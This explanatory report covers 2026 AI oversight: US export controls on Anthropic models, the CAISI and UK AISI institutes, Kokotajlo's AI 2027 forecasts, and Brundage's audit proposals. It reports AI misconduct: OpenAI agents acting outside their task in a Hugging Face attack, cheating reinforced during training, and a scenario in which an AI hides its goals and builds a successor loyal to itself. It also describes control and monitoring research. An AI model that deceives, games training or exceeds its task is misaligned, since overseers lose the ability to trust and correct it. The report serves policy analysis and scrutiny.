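On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Lutnick, saying that the company now needed an export licence for its Mythos and Fable models, which the government considered dangerous. The requirement covered any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which calls the step unprecedented.

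According to a letter from five Democratic senators published in August (U.S. Senate, 2026), Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within hours because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. The senators write that the government first cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak. According to Fortune (2026), Tom Brown, the former OpenAI engineer who co-founded Anthropic, met Lutnick and other officials to negotiate, while Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction. On June 26 the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls.

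CAISI had little influence on the outcome, although Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI also had little influence when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month.

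Some of this account relies on anonymous sources, but it is consistent with what the five senators asked the administration in August. They asked which agencies evaluate a model's risk, which decide what to do about it, and specifically what role CAISI plays. They would probably not have needed to ask if CAISI's evaluation had visibly driven the decision.

The government therefore has people who can test a model and people who can take it off the market, but the testers had little influence on the people with that power. This is a problem even if the government was right to intervene. If officials can suspend a model because of a narrow jailbreak and restore it 18 days later after private talks, companies learn that political relationships may matter as much as safety. The senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one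 Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension.

### Who runs CAISI now

Fall resigned in July, about three months after his appointment. The Commerce Department told Axios that the post was always meant to be temporary and that it expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, took over as acting head. By early November there was still no permanent director.

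CAISI has moved closer to the White House. In October The Information reported that three of its senior officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, while others think the center may gain influence and money. CAISI's testers had little influence in June, so closer contact with decision-makers could help, but only if the testers can still deliver unwelcome results.

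CAISI was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order.

It is not clear exactly when Christiano's role changed. Transformer still called him head of AI safety in mid-2026. In September the OpenAI Foundation announced that he was joining its board and used the present tense to describe him as a senior technical adviser at CAISI, while Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) used the past tense. The Foundation presumably checked its announcement with him, so he had probably moved to the advisory post by then without leaving CAISI. No end date appears to be public.

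His work as a government tester had stopped anyway. The Foundation said he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models, which were the main job the Commerce Department had given him in 2024. Recusal is the right way to handle a seat on the board of a company that CAISI tests, but the center lost the part of his expertise it had hired him for.

### Irving and Leung at the UK institute

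In 2018, while at OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving wrote a paper with Christiano and Dario Amodei on training AI systems by having them debate each other in front of a human judge. Amodei later founded a frontier AI company, while Irving and Christiano went to work for governments. Irving spent several years at Google DeepMind before leaving in December 2023 to become research director at UK AISI. He started there in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist.

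Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he at first spent most of his advisory time on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation engineers have written them for decades. For an AI model, the main claim might be that it will not help an amateur build a biological weapon. The developer could support this by showing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that safeguards stop it from sharing that knowledge. Reviewers then attack whichever claim the argument depends on. If it depends on the safeguards and a tester finds a reliable jailbreak in an afternoon, the case fails, however carefully the company monitored the model's training. Anthropic's sabotage reports, which METR reviews, are similar arguments.

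UK AISI formed a team for safety cases soon after Irving arrived and later split it up, because different risks needed different work. Companies already have defences against people who want help with biological weapons, so the institute can attack those defences directly. When it began to study how to control a misaligned model, no company had defences to attack, so one team of its researchers built simulated defences and another tried to beat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started to monitor their own AI agents, though Irving does not say that UK AISI's research was the reason. He thinks alignment is even harder to check from outside.

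Irving also had a small part in the promises that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In his first days at the institute, officials asked him to check the technical details in the wording. The companies promised to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. A vague phrase in such a text can let every signatory avoid its commitments, so a few days of an expert's time may have been very valuable. Anthropic still dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, despite the careful wording.

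Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, previously worked on governance at OpenAI. According to Transformer, she is also the prime minister's AI adviser. That role gives the institute's technical staff a direct route to the head of government, and CAISI's staff have had no comparable access. Transformer also says UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation. Irving says he has often seen technical research shape important policy choices, but he adds that much of this happens in private. Outsiders therefore have to rely on his account.

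### Irving's case for independent research

When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed most of the research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, where he would have better access to the best models and more computing power. He now calls this "a bad take".

He argues that some research is easier to do inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the newest models or full-scale training runs. People who work there can easily come to think this research matters most. That belief, along with shared tastes and some groupthink, leads the companies' safety teams to try a fairly narrow range of strategies. Nobody knows whether those strategies will be enough, and outside groups can try others. ARC's mathematical work, for example, differs from anything the frontier companies are known to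 be doing at scale.

This matters for the question of an offset because outside groups would add little if they only repeated what company teams already do, with less money and worse access. Irving has worked on safety inside two frontier companies and in government, so he can compare them better than most people. But he is leaving UK AISI to found an alignment research nonprofit, so he will soon depend on donors who need to believe him.

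He announced the move in 2026 and said he was returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He did not name the new nonprofit, which will pursue several approaches to alignment at once because he thinks no single one is very likely to work. He did not leave in protest, as he will continue to advise UK AISI and still calls it his favourite job. The institute loses its chief scientist, but the harm to the field may be small if the nonprofit tries something the companies have neglected.

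### How the two institutes compare

CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer reports that it also has about $5 million in 2026 from a loan spread over two years, and that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's total. ABC News reports that the British budget is about eight times the $10 million from Congress alone. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

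| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Can require tests or block a release | No | No |
| Yearly budget | About $15 million | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Leadership | Two directors gone since April 2026, now an acting head | Interim director appointed in September 2025 |
| Public reports on models | Mostly stopped in June 2026 | Continuing |
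| Flaws credited to it in the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |

A system card is a company's description of a new model and its tests. The last row is the best public evidence of which institute affects releases more, because a company that knows about a flaw can fix it or add a safeguard. The row may understate CAISI's contribution, since CAISI could have reported flaws that the companies did not credit or could not discuss, and in 2025 it found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Even so, UK AISI found several flaws in models from both companies, and most of the difference is probably due to UK AISI's money and staff.

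Neither institute has the authority to stop a model's release, and there is no public evidence that either has done so on its own. UK AISI has the better record, but the British government has less control over American companies than the US government does. If UK AISI found that a new Claude model was too dangerous, it could tell Anthropic, British ministers and its American counterpart, but it could not do what Lutnick did with one letter.

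Congress may make CAISI more stable. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish CAISI, and would authorize up to $20 million a year, about a quarter of UK AISI's budget. A more ambitious draft would authorize $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire these auditors but could ignore their recommendations. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The bill that advanced would not require companies to submit their models for testing or the White House to listen to the testers.

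## Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting project

Daniel Kokotajlo tries to warn people about AI models that nobody has built yet, whereas METR and the government institutes test existing ones. His nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, publishes detailed forecasts of how AI companies might automate their own research and lose control of the resulting AI. Even an accurate forecast lowers risk only if someone makes a better decision because of it.

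### The resignation and the equity dispute

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, where he wrote internal reports about how the race to build AGI might unfold, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He resigned in April 2024. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) says he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely about the industry.

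OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit papers promising never to criticize it. If they refused, the papers let the company cancel their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. The New York Times put his stake at about $1.7 million, and he estimated that it made up 85% of his family's net worth. People who signed also had to keep the agreement secret, so few outsiders knew about it until Kelsey Piper reported on it in Vox in May 2024.

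Altman replied that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. Within a week of her first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticize the company, unless the promise was mutual, and dropped that clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, though he could not have known he would when he refused to sign.

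### What happens in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo already had a reputation as a forecaster. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. It got many things wrong, as he, Lifland and colleagues acknowledge in *AI 2027*, but more than a year before ChatGPT's release it predicted models that reason step by step, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

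*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the sequel. Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging. *Introducing AI 2027* also lists Jonas Vollmer on the project's team. Vollmer's venture capital firm invested early in Anthropic, so the project has at least one financial tie to a spin-out lab.

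The authors chose a detailed story even though each detail made it less likely to come true as written. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true but that working through specific events is still valuable. Readers can check a specific story against events and can notice problems that a general warning would leave out.

In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains a series of AI agents, each of which helps build the next. China steals one of them early in 2027. By March, OpenBrain's agents can do all of its programming, and by autumn its newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person. Agent-4 has also developed goals of its own, which it hides while it works on its successor. OpenBrain's staff find evidence of this, someone leaks it to the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide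 whether to keep using the model.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps Agent-4 running because China is only months behind. Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to it instead of to people, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside alignment researchers, and OpenBrain trains new models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a handful of people control the world's most powerful technology. Some critics worry that the story encourages the race with China that it describes.

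Kokotajlo and his co-authors want neither ending. Their own proposal, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The title of *AI 2027* has misled some readers. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but they gave later years enough probability to push their median dates past 2027. Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 when they started writing and 2028 by the time they published.

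### How the model gets from programming to superintelligence

The forecast behind the story starts with the date of the first "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do the programming in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. In their simplest method, the forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizons. They guess how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as a superhuman coder, work out how many doublings away that is, and estimate how long each doubling will take.

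They then estimate, as a multiplier, how much such a system would speed up research as a whole. With a multiplier of 3, a company makes 12 months of progress in 4 months. The multiplier is much smaller than the speedup in programming, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them. *AI 2027* uses a multiplier of about 5 for a superhuman coder.

Faster research produces better AI researchers, which raise the multiplier again. To estimate how long this takes, the authors guess how many years people would need to reach each later milestone without AI, then divide by the rising multiplier.

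| Step | Time for people alone | Multiplier | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5, rising to 25 | About 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25, rising to 250 | About 3.5 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence | 95 years | 250, rising to 2,000 | About 2 months |

The last column assumes that the multiplier grows by the same percentage for each equal amount of progress. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the first step would take almost ten months instead of five. On these figures, 118 years of human research would take less than a year.

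Nobody has data on how long people would take to invent superintelligence, so the second column is guesswork. The feedback could also stall. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who debates Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), doubts that AI researchers could keep getting much more out of a fixed supply of computing power and data. He puts the chance of such a runaway process in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Tadepalli (2026) reports another objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, that an AI could be excellent at AI research and still need a long time to collect the data required to master other fields. Most of the disagreement about superintelligence concerns these later steps, for which there is much less evidence than for programming.

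### titotal's criticism of the growth curve

The most detailed criticism of the model came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal went through the model's code, which is only about 300 lines long, and objected above all to how it extends the time horizon.

Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes 5 months. On an ordinary exponential curve, every later doubling also takes 5 months, so 10 doublings take 50 months and 20 take 100. The model gave a little under half of its weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, 10 doublings take 33 months and 20 take 44, and the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, wherever it started. If today's models were a thousand times worse, which is about 10 doublings, a target that is now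 10 doublings away would be 20 away, and the forecast would move by only 11 months. A forecast should depend much more than that on how good AI is now.

The forecasters had a reason to expect some acceleration. Going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, and an AI that could do everything people can would have no upper limit on its time horizon. But this does not justify assuming that each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last. titotal also found that the curve fit past data poorly and that the model left out uncertainty about some of its most influential inputs.

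Other readers who ran or studied the model mostly agreed with titotal's critique of the curve. *The practical value of flawed models* calls the critique phenomenal, and its author had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero in an earlier test of the code. But the post also defends using flawed models, because people have to base their plans on something. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* thanks titotal for the substance but argues that the critique demands too close a match with past data in several places.

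Lifland checked titotal's critique for errors before it came out, and he released a corrected model on June 8, 2025. titotal thought the correction answered some of the objections but not most. The authors argued that publishing even a poor model was useful because it showed where their dates came from and let people like titotal find the mistakes. Lifland had never fully trusted the model. Its median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he chose 2030 to allow for errors he had not found, and later said he was glad he did.

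The project replaced the model in December 2025, but the new one is also sensitive to its inputs, so titotal's main complaint still applies to the model meant to address it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the new model. Changing just one of these, which controls whether time horizons grow superexponentially, could move the forecast date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

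### How the forecast dates have moved

The project has changed its dates several times and has also changed its milestone. Since December 2025 it has used the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly an AI so useful that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best ones without any AI.

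| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 in the story, December 2028 in the model, 2030 for Lifland |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 for Kokotajlo, early 2032 for Lifland |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 for Kokotajlo, mid-2030 for Lifland |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 for Kokotajlo |
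| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 for all the authors |

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the original timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

The December model put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the previous forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the programming. METR's trial with experienced programmers, which came out after *AI 2027*, had shown that early 2025 tools could slow them down.

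Most of that delay disappeared within months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's new measurements showed faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every 4 months, this second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

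In August the AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on time horizons by adding two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The project assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The added part would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of 5 months per doubling, that would take 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

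All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement should have reassured him only a little, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit that they may have favored numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

The largest revision came on November 10, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic's speed. METR had credited AI with about 80% of the rise in speed from 1 to 1.9. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That would put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. A 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity would speed up progress much less, because progress also depends on computing power.

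Their own model had not predicted this. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%. They responded partly by keeping only the runs of the model that matched METR's figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in a straight line, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The simpler methods deserve more trust here. The forecasters don't know why their model was wrong about the past few months, so there is little reason to trust the predictions of the few runs that happened to match.

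The new forecast is also subject to the uncertainty in METR's estimate. At the low end of METR's range, an overall speedup of 1.3, the same 80% share would make AI's contribution about 1.24 instead of 1.7. Tadepalli also thinks the 80% share is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a major cause of the speedup, but did not rule out growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments.

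Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up Anthropic's staff as much as they report. In informal polls, they said they worked up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even with a speedup of 7, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their computing power, to keep frontier AI rather than return to an older model. That implies a speedup of about 1.3. The speedups at the two companies may differ, but people probably judge such trade-offs more carefully than they judge their own speed.

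Other observers shifted their forecasts in the same direction as the project, but by less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Kokotajlo himself sounded a little less certain on Patel's podcast in late November, when he called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not" in 2027. In September he had told the Senate there was about a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

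### The predictions so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story with events. They calculated how fast each measurable quantity had grown relative to the prediction and found that, overall, actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gave a higher median of 84%, but they preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 were about computing power.

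The AI Futures Project expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The actual score was lower, and the project called progress "surprisingly slow". It had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025.

Most of the descriptions of 2025 were more accurate. The story described AI agents as impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and increasingly useful to programmers, and *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* judged this broadly accurate. But the story gave OpenBrain a lead of 3 to 9 months over its rivals, while the real lead among American companies was between zero and two months. This error matters to anyone using the story to think about the race effect, because a company with a two-month lead has much less time to spend on safety than one with a nine-month lead.

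By August the authors put the pace at 70–90%. The two figures are not fully comparable, because in the meantime the project had removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the story's poor predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores. Faster progress in 2026 probably explains some of the rise, but it's not clear how much.

The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close to accurate, but the one on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was not. It has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving them priority in getting computing power, and the authors saw no sign that this had happened. Their prediction that the best Chinese models would be six months behind was about right, since one analysis put the gap at seven months. They had expected the leading company to be secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI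 was that secure if AI agents counted as possible attackers. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though they suspect they chose a bad survey to measure it.

Few outsiders have graded *AI 2027* line by line. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares many people's forecasts with results, but Epoch wrote it with the AI Futures Project. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped*, scored several groups of forecasters on the past 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. If *AI 2027* was 10–30% too fast, it did well by comparison.

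*AI 2027 vs. Reality* argues that alignment problems arrived earlier than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, and well before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 came later and fits this argument well. About a thousand OpenAI agents took part in actions that, according to Kokotajlo, they knew were outside their task. In the scenario, nothing as serious comes to light until the autumn of 2027. OpenAI's agents were also much easier to catch than the scenario's Agent-4, which is reassuring for now.

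The central prediction of *AI 2027* is still open. No company has an AI that can replace its researchers, and the scenario does not predict one until the second half of 2027. If one appears then, *AI 2027* will have been more accurate than the authors' more careful forecast of December 2025. The argument for the 2027 date would still be flawed, because titotal was right about the curve.

### Being read and changing a decision

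*AI 2027* reached a very large audience for a forecast by a small nonprofit. Newspapers covered it in the week it came out, and Kokotajlo's newsletter now has more than 29,000 subscribers. Within two days of the November revision, 凤凰网 told Chinese readers in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive next year.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read "AI 2027." When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Vance evidently knew the paper's argument, but there is no sign that it changed the administration's policy.

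On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley. He called for AI companies to be much more open about what happens inside them, and complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents with groups of rogue agents and had given it just six days on its premises. He also proposed moving computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI each use around half of their computing power for research and development, and suggested that cutting this to 10%, for example, would slow the race considerably. Neither proposal has become law.

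Kokotajlo also told the senators that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but had not yet done so in any meaningful way. His forecasts may have made it easier for them to acknowledge that need, but it's hard to tell, because the Hugging Face attack and METR's findings also gave them reason to. No government or frontier company appears to have publicly credited *AI 2027* with changing a specific decision.

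Kokotajlo's clearest influence is still on OpenAI's decision to change its exit papers. Piper's reporting forced the company to act, but his refusal to sign gave her a named person who had been willing to lose most of his family's wealth over the clause. Researchers who left OpenAI afterwards could criticize the company without risking equity they had already earned.

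## Audits, legal challenges and a seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI changed its exit papers in 2024 because Piper's reporting had embarrassed it. Public embarrassment changes a company's behavior only if outsiders find out and the company cares, so some former OpenAI staff have looked for more dependable ways to constrain AI companies. Miles Brundage wants independent auditors to inspect these companies. Others asked two state attorneys general to stop OpenAI from removing itself from the control of its founding charity. In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined that charity's board and the committee that can block OpenAI from releasing a model.

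### How an audit differs from an evaluation

Brundage announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, a little over a year after he left OpenAI. He said AI companies "kind of write their own rules" and nobody forces them to work with outside safety experts (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

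An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, while an audit checks whether a company's safety claims are true and its practices meet a standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that auditors need "deep, secure access to non-public information". Suppose a company says that nobody can copy its newest model without two executives' approval. No test of the model could show whether this is true, so an auditor would have to read the access logs, try to get around the controls, and ask staff what happens when one of the executives is away.

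Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which can happen within days or weeks for an AI system. In April, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this shift from auditing models to auditing companies and the weaknesses of the California and New York laws on safety frameworks.

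METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports already do part of this by comparing the company's claims with non-public evidence. But METR has to negotiate what it may look at. For its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR and OpenAI agreed on a scope that excluded how the agents' behavior arose during training, according to Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its own report, published the same day, that elaborate cheating had become more common in one of the training runs behind the model, and that training had then reinforced it. So METR could not examine the stage at which the problem seems to have developed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods and adjust the scope when new issues emerge.

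### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor's conclusion can be trusted. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor must accept without verifying.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly one AI system, with limited access | Much of what the company says | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
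| 2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Little | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The same range, with enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Nothing that could hide a significant deception | Not yet feasible |

The access they propose includes a model's internals and training, the company's use of computing power, its governance records and interviews with its staff. Auditors would get more access at higher levels.

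Suppose a company claims to monitor every AI agent it uses internally. At level 1, an auditor might test whether the monitoring software catches a misbehaving agent, then rely on the company's account of where it uses the software. At level 2, the auditor might also interview engineers and read the records of past alarms. At level 3, the auditor would look for agents the company had failed to mention. At level 4, the auditor would have to rule out agents running on computers the company had deliberately hidden.

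Kahn reports that level 4 is meant to be "treaty grade", meaning good enough for international agreements on AI safety. The two highest levels matter most for slowing the race between AI companies, because a company that agrees to slow down needs to know that its rivals aren't cheating. Embedded evaluators, such as METR's team at Anthropic, are probably closest to level 2 today.

Better access would not help much if auditors were lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that AI auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. Brundage has suggested that AI companies could pay into a common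 fund, or pay their auditors without being allowed to choose them.

### AVERI's money and its first test

AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched, out of the $13 million it wanted to pay for 14 staff and two years of work. One of its donors, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI products and writes standards that auditors could check. Two people who co-wrote AVERI's paper work there. The insurer stands to gain if companies adopt the kind of audits AVERI recommends, though it may well believe in auditing too.

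AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts it from their other current and former employees. METR turns down money from any employee of a frontier company. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI's donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. That is plausible, but current employees often own shares in their company, and a damaging audit could lower their value. AVERI said at its launch that it would not conduct audits itself, so donors would have no audit findings to influence. The greater danger is that donations would lead AVERI to recommend weaker standards, though a few small gifts would hardly be enough to do that. AVERI also accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

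In August 2026, AVERI reported on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that addressed a practical problem with outside testing. Outside evaluators usually send their questions to the company's computers, where the company could read them and train its next model to answer them well. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but companies almost never hand over a model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

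AVERI and Google used a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its contents secret even from the computer's owner. Both sides first approved the code that would run there. Google then loaded the encrypted model, and AVERI loaded encrypted questions from an unused set. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Some of the code was also secret, so the designers planned to let Google hide parts of it as long as those parts could use only approved operations, none of which could send the questions out.

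The test did not fully meet this design. Mint Research reports that some of Google's code could not be inspected or restricted in this way, and that confirmation of what had run in the enclave came from Google's own services. By one estimate, the encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost. Legal agreements and code review took most of the effort.

This was an evaluation, not an audit, by AVERI's own definition, and it used a small model that Google had released about a year earlier. AVERI gave its results only to Google, so the public learned nothing about the model's safety. Still, government testers could use the same method with classified questions about weapons, if engineers can make it work for the largest models, which need many chips instead of one.

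### The White House accord and the first audit law

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, American AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Because of the "or", a company could keep the pledge by hiring an evaluator to run a narrow test on a finished model, without letting anyone check its security or its internal use of AI. Companies may take this promise more seriously than most, because in June the administration showed that it could take a company's models off the market. But they could still drop it, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

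Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, after AVERI endorsed it. The law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire independent auditors each year to check their compliance, and to publish a summary of the results. Mint Research does not say how much AVERI's endorsement influenced lawmakers.

The Illinois requirement starts on January 1, 2028. If Kokotajlo and his colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the first compulsory audits will come too late for the period that worries them most. The law might not last that long, because President Trump has signed an executive order against states that regulate AI. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time.

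Brundage also hopes that insurers, investors and large customers will demand audits. These groups could act faster than lawmakers, but they mostly care about losses they would have to pay for. An insurer, for example, has more reason to ask whether a model will wipe a client's database than whether it could cause a loss of control so severe that no claimants would survive.

### A right to warn

Auditors learn more if a company's staff can talk to them without fear. In June 2024, a few weeks after the dispute over Kokotajlo's equity became public, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Jacob Hilton, who by then worked at ARC. Four of the eleven still worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously.

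The signers pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers that worried them were unregulated. They asked companies not to forbid or punish criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. If those channels failed, the signers wanted employees to be free to publish confidential information about risks, as long as they avoided releasing trade secrets unnecessarily.

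California turned part of this into law with SB 53. Since January 2026, the law has protected employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if their employer has broken no other law. The largest developers must also let staff report such dangers anonymously within the company. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

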